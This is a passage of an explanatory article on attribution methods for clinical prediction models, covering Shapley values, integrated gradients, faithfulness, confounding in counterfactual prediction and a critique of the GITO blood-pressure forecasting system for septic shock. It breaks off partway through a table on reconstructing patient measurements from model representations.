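# Variable attribution in clinical prediction models, and whether it shows what the model and the clinician rely on

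## What attribution, counterfactual prediction and faithfulness mean

Variable attribution methods divide a single prediction of a statistical model among its input variables. A clinical prediction model takes data a hospital has recorded about a patient, such as age, heart rate and blood lactate, and returns a number, such as the probability that the patient will die during the stay. An attribution method takes the model and the patient's data and gives each variable a score, which is positive if the patient's value raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it.

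People want such scores because the models are opaque. Many are neural networks or large collections of decision trees, whose arithmetic nobody can follow by eye. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that practising clinicians count the lack of explanations among the main barriers to using these models. The two methods that matter most here come from game theory and economics. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley worked out how to split the joint payoff of a cooperative game among its players, and later theorists extended his rule to sharing the cost of a project among the people who want it. Attribution treats the variables as players and the prediction as the payoff.

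A model predicts a 0.60 risk of death for a patient with a heart rate of 120 beats per minute and a lactate of 4 mmol/L, and the screen shows "heart rate: +0.2" beside the prediction. A doctor could read this in several ways. Heart rate might account for 0.2 of the difference between the model's outputs for this patient and for some reference patient. The model might return 0.40 if the heart rate were normal. Slowing the heart might cut the patient's risk of dying by 20 percentage points. Or heart rate might deserve about that much weight in the doctor's own judgement. The usual methods compute only the first of these, and the doctor still needs to know the scale to interpret it. Software often works in log-odds rather than probabilities. On that scale, a score of 0.2 multiplies the odds by about 1.22, which raises a 10 per cent risk to roughly 12 per cent.

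### Two ways to divide a prediction

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) formally defines attribution relative to a baseline. For a model $F$ and a patient whose $d$ variables have the values $x=(x_1,\dots,x_d)$, the baseline $x'$ is the set of reference values with which the method compares the patient. An attribution is a list of $d$ numbers, in which the $i$-th number is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$ relative to $x'$. A black image is a natural baseline for a network that classifies images, but medicine has no equally obvious neutral patient, and the attributions change with the choice of baseline.

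The Shapley value of variable $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ variables, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$, and $|S|$ is the size of that group. The function $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the variables in $S$ are "present", which in the simplest version means that the others take their baseline values. The term in square brackets is the change in the prediction when variable $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the variables are put in random order. So $\phi_i$ is the average change in the prediction from adding variable $i$, over all the orders in which the patient's values could be added.

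Computing the scores exactly takes $2^d$ evaluations of $v$, which is more than a million for twenty variables. SHAP, the family of methods that Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, consists mostly of ways to reduce this computation, such as sampling some of the groups or exploiting the structure of a particular kind of model. For a linear model with weights $w_i$ and independent variables, the exact score is simply $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, so no approximation is needed.

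Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, takes another route from the baseline to the patient:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, all the variables move together in a straight line from their baseline values to the patient's. The partial derivative $\partial F/\partial x_i$ measures how sensitive the prediction is to a tiny change in variable $i$ at each point on the line. The integral averages this sensitivity along the line, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the difference between the patient's value of variable $i$ and its baseline value. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over tens or hundreds of steps.

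A model's sensitivity to a variable at the patient's own values can miss that variable's contribution to the prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then goes flat. On the flat part the derivative is zero, so the variable gets no credit even though it accounts for the entire rise. A mortality model that levels off at high lactate would likewise give lactate no credit in the patients with the highest levels. Methods that use derivatives also need a model that has them, which rules out ordinary tree ensembles.

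Both methods have a property usually called completeness:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\text{score of variable } i)=F(x)-F(x').$$

Shapley values add up to $F(x) - F(x')$ because the prediction starts at $F(x')$ and ends at $F(x)$ whatever order the variables are added in. The steps in each order add up to this difference, and so do their averages over all orders. (If $v$ averages over a population of reference patients, the average prediction replaces $F(x')$.) With completeness, a score of 0.2 accounts for 0.2 of the difference in prediction. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) identifies completeness as the property that gives a score's size and sign their meaning.

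LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), instead fits a simple model to the complex model's predictions for cases similar to the patient and uses the simple model's coefficients as the scores. These scores need not add up to the prediction.

### A calculation by hand

Let $h$ measure heart rate, so that 80 beats per minute is $h=0$ and 120 is $h=1$. Let $l$ measure lactate, with 1 mmol/L at $l=0$ and 4 mmol/L at $l=1$. Suppose that the whole model is

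$$F(h,l)=0.10+0.10\,h+0.20\,l+0.20\,hl.$$

The last term is an interaction, so a fast heart rate adds more risk when lactate is also high. The baseline patient has $h=l=0$ and a predicted risk of 0.10. The patient on the ward has $h=l=1$ and a predicted risk of 0.60, which leaves a difference of 0.50 to divide between the two variables.

Each variable's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders in which the variables can be added. Adding heart rate first raises the prediction from 0.10 to 0.20, a contribution of 0.10. Adding it after lactate raises the prediction from 0.30 to 0.60, a contribution of 0.30. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.20. Lactate contributes 0.20 when added first and 0.40 when added second, so its Shapley value is 0.30.

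For integrated gradients, the sensitivity to heart rate is $0.10+0.20\,l$. On the straight line from baseline to patient, $l=\alpha$, and

$$\mathrm{IG}_h=\int_0^1(0.10+0.20\,\alpha)\,d\alpha=0.20,\qquad \mathrm{IG}_l=\int_0^1(0.20+0.20\,\alpha)\,d\alpha=0.30.$$

The two methods agree, and the scores sum to 0.50 as they should. The heart rate score is the "+0.2" on the screen, but no single change to heart rate moves this model's output by 0.2. Setting the patient's heart rate back to 80 lowers the prediction by 0.30, from 0.60 to 0.30. Raising the baseline patient's heart rate to 120 increases the prediction by 0.10. The score is the average of these two changes. A doctor who takes it to mean that the patient's risk would be 0.40 with a normal heart rate overestimates the model's prediction by ten percentage points.

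The agreement between the methods is a feature of this simple kind of interaction. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients puts the whole change on $x_1$, because the smaller value sets the output all along the line. The Shapley value is ½ for each variable, since neither achieves anything until the other has moved. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, add the function $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(5,1)$: integrated gradients splits the total of 216 into 180 and 36, the Shapley value into 170 and 46. (They also print 2.5 and −1.5 as the Shapley values of the minimum at $(5,1)$, but their own formula gives ½ and ½ there as well.)

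Shapley values and integrated gradients can be pictured as using different routes across a square, with the baseline patient at one corner and the real patient at the opposite one. The Shapley value averages over the routes along the edges, so it includes the two corners that combine one patient's heart rate with the other's lactate. Integrated gradients follows the diagonal. Neither route is a mistake. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 survey by Sarpong and Commey, uses a two-variable product to illustrate more generally that attributions can disagree without any being wrong, because they are based on different comparisons.

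### What it means for a variable to be absent

Computing $v(S)$ requires choosing how to remove a variable, and this choice affects whether a score shows what a model relies on. To remove lactate, one can substitute values from other patients, regardless of what else is known about this patient, or average over the lactate values that are likely given this patient's heart rate, age and blood pressure. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, call the resulting scores interventional and observational Shapley values, respectively.

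They show the difference on a linear model of five-year mortality, fitted to 25,535 people from an American health survey. The model had four inputs: age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional value is zero. Its observational value is nonzero because body mass index correlates with the model's inputs, so knowing it shifts the expected prediction. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same on a model of diabetes progression in which seven of ten variables had no influence, yet the observational method gave credit to all seven.

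Chen and colleagues still see a use for observational values. Someone looking for the genes behind a drug response is more interested in the biology than in one fitted model, and would rather spread credit over all the correlated genes than concentrate it on the few that the model happened to pick. In a simulation with 40 causal genes among 1,000, observational values recovered more of the causal genes than interventional values did. Interventional values also have a drawback, since computing them involves feeding the model combinations of values that no living patient has. But observational values are the wrong choice for showing what a given model relies on, because they can credit a variable the model never received. The label "SHAP" can refer to either kind, since Lundberg and Lee defined their values observationally but approximated them by assuming that the variables are independent,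 which yields interventional values.

### Predicting the outcome of a treatment that the patient did not receive

An ordinary risk model forecasts what will happen under the care that patients usually get, but a doctor choosing a treatment wants to know what would happen to this patient with the drug and without it. Statisticians call these two outcomes *potential outcomes*, and write $Y^1$ for the outcome if the patient receives the treatment and $Y^0$ for the outcome if not. The treatment effect is the difference between their expected values. A counterfactual prediction is a forecast of the potential outcome under a treatment that the patient did not receive. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2025) gives the example of predicting a person's risk of cardiovascular disease without statins, using records in which some people went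 on to take them.

Counterfactual prediction from hospital data is hard, partly because each patient's record contains only the outcome under the treatment they actually had. The other potential outcome is missing, however careful the record-keeping, so nobody can check a counterfactual prediction for a given patient as they could check a weather forecast the next day.

The other trouble is confounding. Doctors do not hand out treatments at random; they treat the patients who seem to need it, and those patients were more likely to die anyway. Some invented figures show how badly this can mislead:

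| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill (100 patients) | 32 of 80 died (40%) | 10 of 20 died (50%) |
| Mildly ill (100 patients) | 1 of 20 died (5%) | 8 of 80 died (10%) |
| All | 33 of 100 died (33%) | 18 of 100 died (18%) |

The drug helps in both rows, and yet treated patients die almost twice as often overall. A model that compares the bottom figures learns that the drug kills. The standard repair is to compare like with like and then average:

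$$E[Y^a\mid X^*]=E\bigl[\,E[Y\mid X,\,A=a]\,\bigm|\,X^*\bigr].$$

$A$ is the treatment given and $a$ is the treatment in question. $X$ is the full set of recorded variables needed to remove the confounding, and $X^*$ is the possibly smaller set that will be available when a doctor uses the model. The inner expectation is the average outcome among patients with the same $X$ who had treatment $a$, and the outer one averages this over the values of $X$ among patients with a given $X^*$. In the table, $X$ is severity and $X^*$ is empty. Half the patients are severely ill, so mortality if everyone took the drug would be half of 40 per cent plus half of 5 per cent, or 22.5 per cent. If nobody took it, mortality would be 30 per cent, so the drug lowers the risk by 7.5 percentage points.

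Boyer and colleagues list the assumptions that make this legitimate. The recorded treatment must be one well-defined thing, so that the outcome observed under it is the potential outcome in question (consistency). Every kind of patient must have had some chance of receiving each treatment (positivity); if all the severely ill patients had taken the drug, the table could not show what happens to them without it. $X$ must also contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. This last condition fails if a doctor prescribed the drug because the patient looked grey but did not record that, and the data would not reveal the failure.

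Adding an attribution to the prediction doesn't fix any of these problems, because the scores only divide up whatever the model returns. If the model has learned the bottom row of the table, a correct attribution will accurately describe a wrong prediction. With one model for treatment and another for no treatment, one can also attribute the difference between their predictions. Both attribution methods are linear, so with the same baseline, each variable's score for the difference is its score under treatment minus its score without treatment. The variables with nonzero scores are effect modifiers, which change how much the treatment helps.

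A *counterfactual explanation*, unlike a counterfactual prediction, is a small change to the inputs that would change the model's prediction. In the worked example, the predicted risk would have been under 0.40 if the lactate had been under 2.5 mmol/L. This is true of the formula and needs no assumption about confounding, but it doesn't imply that a treatment that lowers lactate to 2.5 would help the patient. Chen and colleagues give a similar example from lending. They reset applicants' values to the average, one variable at a time in order of Shapley score, and the predicted risk of default fell much faster with interventional scores than with observational ones. The changes lowered the bank's estimate, but they don't show whether the applicants would actually have been more likely to repay.

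### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) urges language-processing researchers to distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. People regularly confuse the two. The paper warns of a judge who sees a predicted risk of reoffending with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The judge will take the explanation for the model's reasoning and act on it.

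They argue that a test of faithfulness must not rely on people's opinions of an explanation's quality, because people who knew the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. The test must not rely on reference answers that experts write in advance either, because those record what the model ought to do. A match between the top-scoring variables and a list drawn up by clinicians is therefore evidence that the explanation is plausible, but is not by itself evidence that it is faithful.

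An explanation that helps users make better decisions is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions with the highlights than without them, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

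They also concede that the field has no agreed formal definition of a model's "reasoning process", and they expect that probably no explanation will ever be perfectly faithful, because any summary omits something. They therefore want methods judged by how faithful they are for a particular model and kind of input. In the worked example, the scores of 0.20 and 0.30 are correct but don't show whether the model has an interaction. The model $0.10+0.20\,h+0.30\,l$, which has none, would produce the same scores, and in that model a normal heart rate really would lower the patient's risk to 0.40.

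Even then, it can be unclear what an explanation should be faithful to. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, took 307 people with mild cognitive impairment and complete test results, hid the results of costly tests such as brain scans for amyloid, and had a model predict who would develop Alzheimer's disease. Across five ways of handling the gaps, between 12 and 23 per cent of the total attribution went to tests whose results were hidden from the model. Kamalov counts this as unfaithful. One could object that the model did compute with the filled-in values, so the attribution may accurately describe its calculation. It is still misleading about the patient, because a doctor who sees "amyloid scan" high on the list will think that the patient had one.

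In a hypothetical example, three intensive-care doctors agree, before seeing either model's output, that lactate is the decisive variable for a certain kind of patient. One of the hospital's two models depends on lactate, while the other depends on the serial number of the bedside monitor, because the newest monitors happen to be in the room for the sickest patients.

| The prediction depends on | The explanation names | Faithful? | Plausible to the three doctors? |
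|---|---|---|---|
| lactate | lactate | yes | yes |
| monitor serial number | monitor serial number | yes | no |
| monitor serial number | lactate | no | yes |
| lactate | monitor serial number | no | no |

The explanation in the second row is the most useful of the four, since it would get the model withdrawn. The one in the third row is dangerous, and it can arise without any unusual malfunction. Sick patients have high lactate and lie next to new monitors, so the two variables correlate. An observational Shapley value would therefore attribute importance to lactate even in a model that does not use it, as happened with body mass index in the mortality model.

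### Three questions about one variable

When a screen highlights lactate, three separate questions are open:

1. Does the model use lactate?
2. Do clinicians use lactate?
3. Does lactate affect the patient's outcome?

Claims about the model, clinicians and the outcome each need different evidence. To test what the model relies on, one changes its input and observes its output. Showing that lactate can be recovered from the model's internal state is not enough, because a model can contain information it doesn't use, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. To find out what clinicians rely on, one has to observe or ask them, and report which clinicians were studied and how. Claims about the outcome need a randomised trial, or hospital records together with the assumptions that Boyer and colleagues set out.

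The model and the doctor can rely on different variables, and a variable either of them relies on need not cause the patient's death. The model uses the monitor's serial number, which the doctor ignores and which has no effect on the patient. The doctor notices that the patient looks grey, but the model can't use this because no one recorded it. Both may well rely on lactate, but that wouldn't settle whether lactate causes death, since a high value may be a sign that the patient is likely to die without being the cause.

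## Explaining blood pressure forecasts for a patient with septic shock

GITO (short for "Generalized and Interpretable Treatment Outcome") forecasts the blood pressure of intensive-care patients under several treatment options and shows attributions beside the forecasts. In *Resolving the bias-precision paradox with stochastic causal representation learning for personalized medicine*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe how they built it and follow one patient with septic shock from the hospital record to a written treatment preference. In septic shock, an infection widens the blood vessels until the blood pressure is too low to supply the organs. Doctors can give vasopressors, drugs that narrow the vessels, but too high a dose raises the pressure too much. A doctor therefore wants to know how the pressure would change with and without the drug, and at least one of those forecasts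 has to be counterfactual.

### From the patient's record to a forecast

The data come from two public databases. MIMIC-III, from a Boston hospital, supplied 25,186 patients who spent 30 to 60 hours in intensive care, although each experiment used a random sample of 5,000 of them. AmsterdamUMCdb supplied another 2,597 from the Netherlands. For every hour, a patient's record holds 25 or 29 measurements such as heart rate and blood glucose (the paper gives both totals), along with age, sex and ethnicity. It also records whether the patient was on vasopressors and whether they were on a ventilator, but not the dose of either treatment. Zhang and colleagues fill gaps with the last recorded value, or with the next one if nothing came before, and rescale each measurement to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

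A neural network called the encoder compresses the history $H_t$ up to hour $t$ into a representation $B_t$, a list of a few dozen numbers. A second network takes this list and a treatment option $a_t$ and forecasts the next hour's blood pressure:

$$B_t=f(H_t),\qquad \hat Y_{t+1}=g(B_t,a_t).$$

To predict further ahead, GITO adds its own forecast to the history as if it were a measurement, then forecasts the next hour. This loop updates only the blood pressure and the treatment, because the model doesn't forecast heart rate or the other measurements. Running the loop once for each treatment option gives four curves: no treatment, vasopressors only, ventilation only, and both.

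The curves show what each treatment would do only if consistency, positivity and the absence of unrecorded confounding hold at every hour. The on/off coding makes consistency doubtful, because "on vasopressors" covers both a very low dose and a maximal one, and these would lead to different blood pressures. Zhang and colleagues leave doses to future work.

### Balancing treated and untreated patients

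Doctors give vasopressors to patients whose blood pressure is falling, so the records are heavily confounded. GITO is one of a family of models that address this by balancing, which means training the encoder to represent treated and untreated patients similarly. In *Causal Transformer for Estimating Counterfactual Outcomes*, Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2022) aim for a representation that helps predict the next outcome but not the current treatment.

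Earlier models in the family use adversarial balancing, which trains two networks against each other. The discriminator learns to detect the treatment from the encoder's representation, and the encoder learns to make the discriminator fail while still supporting a good forecast. In the Counterfactual Recurrent Network, each training step adjusts the encoder in the direction that increases the discriminator's error. The Causal Transformer of Melnychuk and colleagues pushes the discriminator towards giving every treatment the same probability. In ACTIN, which Zhang and colleagues adapted for GITO, the discriminator receives real and shuffled pairs of a representation and a treatment, and the encoder learns to make the two kinds indistinguishable.

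Zhang and colleagues object that balancing discards the information a doctor most needs. Doctors decide who gets vasopressors largely by blood pressure, so a representation that hides the treatment must also hide a good deal about blood pressure. Zhang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which balancing improves average estimates but worsens forecasts for individuals.

Balancing can also make the averages wrong if it is taken to the limit. In the invented drug table of the previous section, severity predicts treatment, so an encoder whose output must not reveal the treatment has to drop severity. The forecasting network then receives only whether each patient took the drug, and it learns the misleading bottom row, which is the error balancing is supposed to prevent. In practice the encoder does not have to drop severity completely, because training also penalizes bad forecasts.

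GITO replaces the discriminator with a formula for how far apart two groups of representations lie, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],\qquad k(x,y)=e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two representations drawn at random from one treatment group, and $y$ and $y'$ are two from another. The function $k$ measures similarity, which is 1 for identical representations and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by $\sigma$. The formula adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. The result is zero only if both groups have the same distribution.

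Suppose a representation is a single number and $\sigma=1$. Two treated patients have representations of 2 and 3, and two untreated patients have representations of 0 and 1. The similarity within each pair is 0.607, and the four similarities between the pairs average 0.222, so the squared discrepancy is $0.607+0.607-2\times0.222=0.77$. If the encoder moves the treated pair to 1 and 2, the average similarity between the pairs rises to 0.587 and the squared discrepancy drops to 0.04.

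The computing time for the full calculation grows with the square of the number of representations, so at each training step GITO estimates the discrepancy from 200 representations drawn at random from each group. Zhang and colleagues call this sampling-based MMD, or sMMD. They multiply it by a weight, add it to the forecasting error, and train the encoder to reduce the total. The weight starts at 0 and reaches 0.46 a tenth of the way through training and 0.99 by halfway, so the encoder trains mainly on forecasting for a short time before balancing has much effect.

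Zhang and colleagues' own mathematics gives little support to their claim that sampling preserves clinical detail because aligning small subsets is a softer constraint than aligning whole groups. As they point out, the expected value of the sampled estimate equals the full discrepancy, so over many steps training still pushes the encoder towards identical distributions. They also report that subsets of 50, 100, 200 and 500 gave errors within half a per cent of each other. If small subsets preserved the detail, their size ought to matter more. Any advantage more likely comes from using a fixed formula, which gives a steadier training signal than a discriminator that keeps changing.

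Other researchers have approached the problem differently. Nguyen, Robles-Granda and Varshney (2026), in *CAETC*, still use adversarial training but keep the representation partly invertible, so that some of the patient's data can be reconstructed from it. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) remove the link between treatment and patient variables without a discriminator. *Synergizing Deconfounding and Temporal Generalization for Time-Series Counterfactual Outcome Estimation* proposes aligning smaller clusters of patients instead of whole treatment groups.

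### How accurate the forecasts are

Zhang and colleagues took three existing models, replaced the adversarial balancing in each with sMMD, and changed nothing else. GITO is the version built on ACTIN. The table gives its root mean squared error, averaged over ten runs. The hospital rows are for forecasts six hours ahead, and the simulation row averages forecasts from one to six steps ahead.

| Test patients | Adversarial balancing | sMMD | No balancing |
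|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, same population as in training | 5.22 | 5.21 | not reported |
| Boston, non-European descent, after training on European descent only | 6.02 | 5.49 | not reported |
| Amsterdam, after training in Boston | 13.65 | 12.87 | not reported |
| Simulated tumour patients, strong confounding | 4.14 | 3.24 | 3.26 |

Changing the balancing method made no difference for patients like those in the training data, but it cut the error by about 9 per cent for non-European patients and by about 6 per cent in Amsterdam, where the errors were more than twice as large as in Boston. The benefit also depended on the model, since the Causal Transformer's error for non-European patients was almost the same with its own balancing (11.35) as with sMMD (11.36).

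The paper describes some of these gains as improvements over "unbalanced" baselines, but all three baseline models use adversarial balancing. It gives no accuracy figure on real patients for a model without balancing, so the hospital results can show only that one kind of balancing beat another, not that balancing is better than using none.

The simulation does include a model without balancing. The simulated tumours grow depending on chemotherapy and radiotherapy, and patients with larger tumours have a higher chance of treatment. The average error was 3.26 without balancing and 3.24 with sMMD, which is not a detectable difference because both figures varied by about 0.9 between runs. Adversarial balancing had a higher average error than either, but it did best on forecasts one step ahead, with an error of 3.57 compared with 4.38 for sMMD and 4.52 for no balancing.

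Researchers disagree about how much balancing contributes in this kind of model. Melnychuk and colleagues report from their ablations that the Causal Transformer needed both its architecture and its balancing loss. Huang, Meng and colleagues (2024) tested balancing on several datasets in *An Empirical Examination of Balancing Strategy for Counterfactual Estimation on Time Series*. They concluded that its effectiveness on time series was an open question and asked the field to re-examine it. The result for the version of GITO without balancing is more consistent with their doubts than with Melnychuk and colleagues' finding.

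The hospital figures also cover only forecasts for the treatment each patient received, so the error of 5.21 doesn't measure GITO's accuracy under the other three options. Programmers can check forecasts for alternative treatments in a simulation by rerunning the same patient with a different treatment, but the simulated patients had tumours, not septic shock.

### The patient with septic shock

Zhang and colleagues chose a MIMIC-III patient whose main diagnosis was septic shock. The patient had spent some time on vasopressors, some on a ventilator and some on neither, and their mean blood pressure had been fluctuating below the target range of 65 to 85 mmHg. GITO's display listed five variables as the most influential. The averages in the last column are for the Boston cohort over the first 24 hours of the stay.

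| Variable | Score | Patient's latest value | Cohort average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate | 0.25 | 17 per minute, rising | 18.6 |
| Heart rate | 0.22 | 68 per minute, rising | 85.0 |
| Tidal volume (air per breath) | 0.20 | 650 mL, stable | not given |
| Systemic vascular resistance | 0.18 | 646 dyn·s/cm⁵, stable | 1,502 |
| Oxygen saturation | 0.15 | 98%, improving | not given |

Systemic vascular resistance measures how strongly the blood vessels resist blood flow, and it is typically low in septic shock. Tidal volume and oxygen saturation have no cohort average because they are missing from what the paper calls the complete list of the model's variables.

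All four forecast curves rose. Without treatment, blood pressure climbed gradually into the target range. With vasopressors, it reached that range faster but eventually rose above the normal range. Ventilation alone gave a moderate improvement, and the two treatments together gave the highest pressure.

GITO then passed the curves, the five scores, the recent values and trends of the five variables, and three charts to GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. GPT-4o wrote four paragraphs and gave each option a preference score: 40 per cent for vasopressors, 30 for no treatment, 20 for ventilation and 10 for both. These percentages came from GPT-4o, as the forecasting model produces only blood pressures. Zhang and colleagues had told GPT-4o to treat a less intensive option as sufficient if its curve reached the target range and stayed there. GPT-4o described the untreated curve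 as reaching the range but still put vasopressors first. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the language model's answers are, is given as 0 in the paper's methods section and 0.7 in the appendix. At 0.7, another run could well have returned a different split.

The treating clinicians chose not to escalate the vasopressors, and the patient's blood pressure recovered to stable levels. This is weak evidence for GITO's reasoning, though Zhang and colleagues take it as corroboration. Their selection criteria state that they picked a patient already recorded as having recovered without vasopressor escalation. All four curves rose, so a recovery would have been consistent with all of them. It is also unclear which curve to compare the recovery with, because not escalating a drug can mean keeping the dose as it is, and GITO codes a patient on a steady dose as "on vasopressors", not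 as untreated. The display had also ranked a different option above the clinicians' choice, so their decision doesn't support its ranking.

### What the five scores can mean

GITO computes its scores with integrated gradients, taking the cohort mean of each variable as the baseline. For variable $i$ and forecast hour $j$, this gives a raw score $\phi_i^{(j)}$. GITO averages the raw scores over the $\tau$ hours of the forecast and converts the averages with a function called softmax:

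$$\bar\phi_i=\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{j=1}^{\tau}\phi_i^{(j)},\qquad \omega_i=\frac{e^{\bar\phi_i}}{\sum_k e^{\bar\phi_k}}.$$

The figure for the septic shock case gives the forecast window as twelve hours, but the appendix gives it as five. Averaging alone loses some information, because a variable that raises the forecast in the first hours and lowers it by the same amount in the last hours gets a score of zero.

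Softmax does more damage. It makes every score positive and makes them add up to 1 whatever the forecast is. Completeness, the property that ties the size of a score to a difference in the prediction, is gone. A score of 0.25 for respiratory rate doesn't stand for 0.25 mmHg, nor for a quarter of the gap between this patient's forecast and the average patient's. The direction is gone as well, as the following two sets of raw scores show:

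| Variable | Raw scores, version A | Raw scores, version B | Displayed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate | +0.51 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Heart rate | +0.38 | −0.13 | 0.22 |
| Tidal volume | +0.29 | −0.22 | 0.20 |
| Systemic vascular resistance | +0.18 | −0.33 | 0.18 |
| Oxygen saturation | 0.00 | −0.51 | 0.15 |

In version A, respiratory rate raises the forecast the most and oxygen saturation has no influence. In version B, respiratory rate has no influence and oxygen saturation lowers the forecast the most. Softmax over these five variables produces the displayed numbers in both cases, because adding the same amount to every raw score doesn't change the result, so a doctor looking at the screen cannot tell which version is true.

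The top five scores add up to 1.00, which is suspicious. According to the paper, GITO applies softmax to all 25 input variables and only then selects the top five, so the other twenty should hold some of the total. Allowing for rounding, they can share at most 0.025. Their raw scores would then have to be on average more than 4 units below that of oxygen saturation, while the top five differ among themselves by only about 0.5. A gap that large is possible, but it seems more likely that the software rescaled the five on their own. There is also uncertainty about the ranking. According to the case study's caption, the variables are ranked by the magnitude of their integrated gradients. That would mean removing the signs at an earlier stage, but the formulas don't include that step.

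Current blood pressure is presumably the best predictor of blood pressure in the next hour, yet it is not among the five variables listed. It may never have been eligible, because GITO receives past blood pressure as a separate input and the paper defines the attribution over the other measurements. Leaving blood pressure out would also distort the scores for later hours. If heart rate changes the forecast for the first hour, and the model then uses that forecast to predict the second, part of heart rate's influence reaches the second hour through the predicted blood pressure and is not counted in heart rate's score.

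An ablation would have settled some of this. It would set the patient's respiratory rate to the cohort mean, rerun the forecasts and measure how far each curve moved, then repeat this for the other variables. GITO takes about 33 milliseconds per forecast on an ordinary processor, so testing 25 variables under four treatment options would take around three seconds. Zhang and colleagues report no such test of the scores. They measured how well a decoder can reconstruct each variable from the representation, and they studied clinicians who saw the explanations, but neither shows whether these forecasts depended on these five variables.

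### One list of scores for four forecasts

The narrative for this patient then connects the scores to the choice of treatment. It states that the stable tidal volume and the rising respiratory rate influence the forecasts, "reinforcing the benefit of vasopressors in this context". But the benefit of vasopressors is a difference between two curves, and a score for one curve doesn't measure that difference. Zhang and colleagues show a single list of scores beside four curves and don't say which treatment option the list is for.

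Some invented figures show what can go wrong. All of them are blood pressures or contributions to blood pressure, in mmHg, and the model has just two variables:

| | No treatment | Vasopressors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the average patient (baseline) | 78 | 84 | +6 |
| Contribution of heart rate | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Contribution of vascular resistance | −5 | +1 | +6 |
| Forecast for this patient | 65 | 77 | +12 |

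Heart rate has the largest contribution under either option, so it would top the list whichever curve the software explained. But it lowers both curves equally, so it doesn't affect whether the drug helps. The drug raises this patient's pressure by 12 mmHg instead of the usual 6, and all of the extra 6 mmHg comes from vascular resistance, which ranks second on one list and has a contribution close to zero on the other.

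The scores for the difference, in the right-hand column, add up to 6 mmHg, the amount by which the drug's effect on this patient exceeds its effect on the average patient. The other 6 mmHg are the baseline, which is not attributed to any variable. If a drug raised everybody's pressure by 30 mmHg, every variable would have a difference score of zero, and a doctor could easily conclude that the drug does nothing.

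GITO could produce this column from the raw scores it already computes, provided that both sets cover the same forecast hours. The subtraction has to come before softmax, because the displayed scores no longer contain the signs and sizes that the subtraction depends on.

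## Whether a model uses the clinical variables that it retains

Besides reporting the scores on GITO's display, Zhang and colleagues tested how well another network can work out a patient's measurements from the encoder's representation of the patient. They conclude that sMMD "selectively preserves clinically decisive variables". The forecasting network may still ignore much of what the representation contains, so the experiment doesn't show that GITO bases its forecasts on the measurements doctors care about, though a doctor could easily read the conclusion that way.

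### Reconstructing the measurements

Zhang and colleagues first trained GITO as usual and then froze the encoder, so that later training could not change it. They then trained a small recurrent network, the decoder, to turn the representations back into the patient's original measurements. The decoder's success on variable $j$ is

$$R_j^2=1-\frac{\sum(x_j-\hat x_j)^2}{\sum(x_j-\bar x_j)^2},$$

where $x_j$ is the true value, $\hat x_j$ is the reconstruction and $\bar x_j$ is the average over all patients and hours. A perfect reconstruction gives 1, and guessing the average every time gives 0. Every encoder loses some detail because it compresses the record, so they did the same with an encoder trained without balancing and took the difference:

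$$\Delta R_j^2=R^2_{j,\text{unbalanced}}-R^2_{j,\text{balanced}}.$$

A positive difference means that balancing removed information about the variable. The table gives the results for the Boston patients, with ACTIN's original adversarial method as the comparison.

| Variable | Class in the paper | Loss, adversarial | Loss, sMMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen pressure in arterial blood (PaO₂) | decisive | 0.09 | 0.04 |
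| Heart rate | decisive | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Respiratory rate, fraction of oxygen in the inhaled air (FiO₂), coma score | decisive | above 0 | below 0 |
| Glucose | general | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Bicarbonate | general | about −0.12 | no figure |
| Magnesium, cholesterol, pH | general | near 0 | near 0 |

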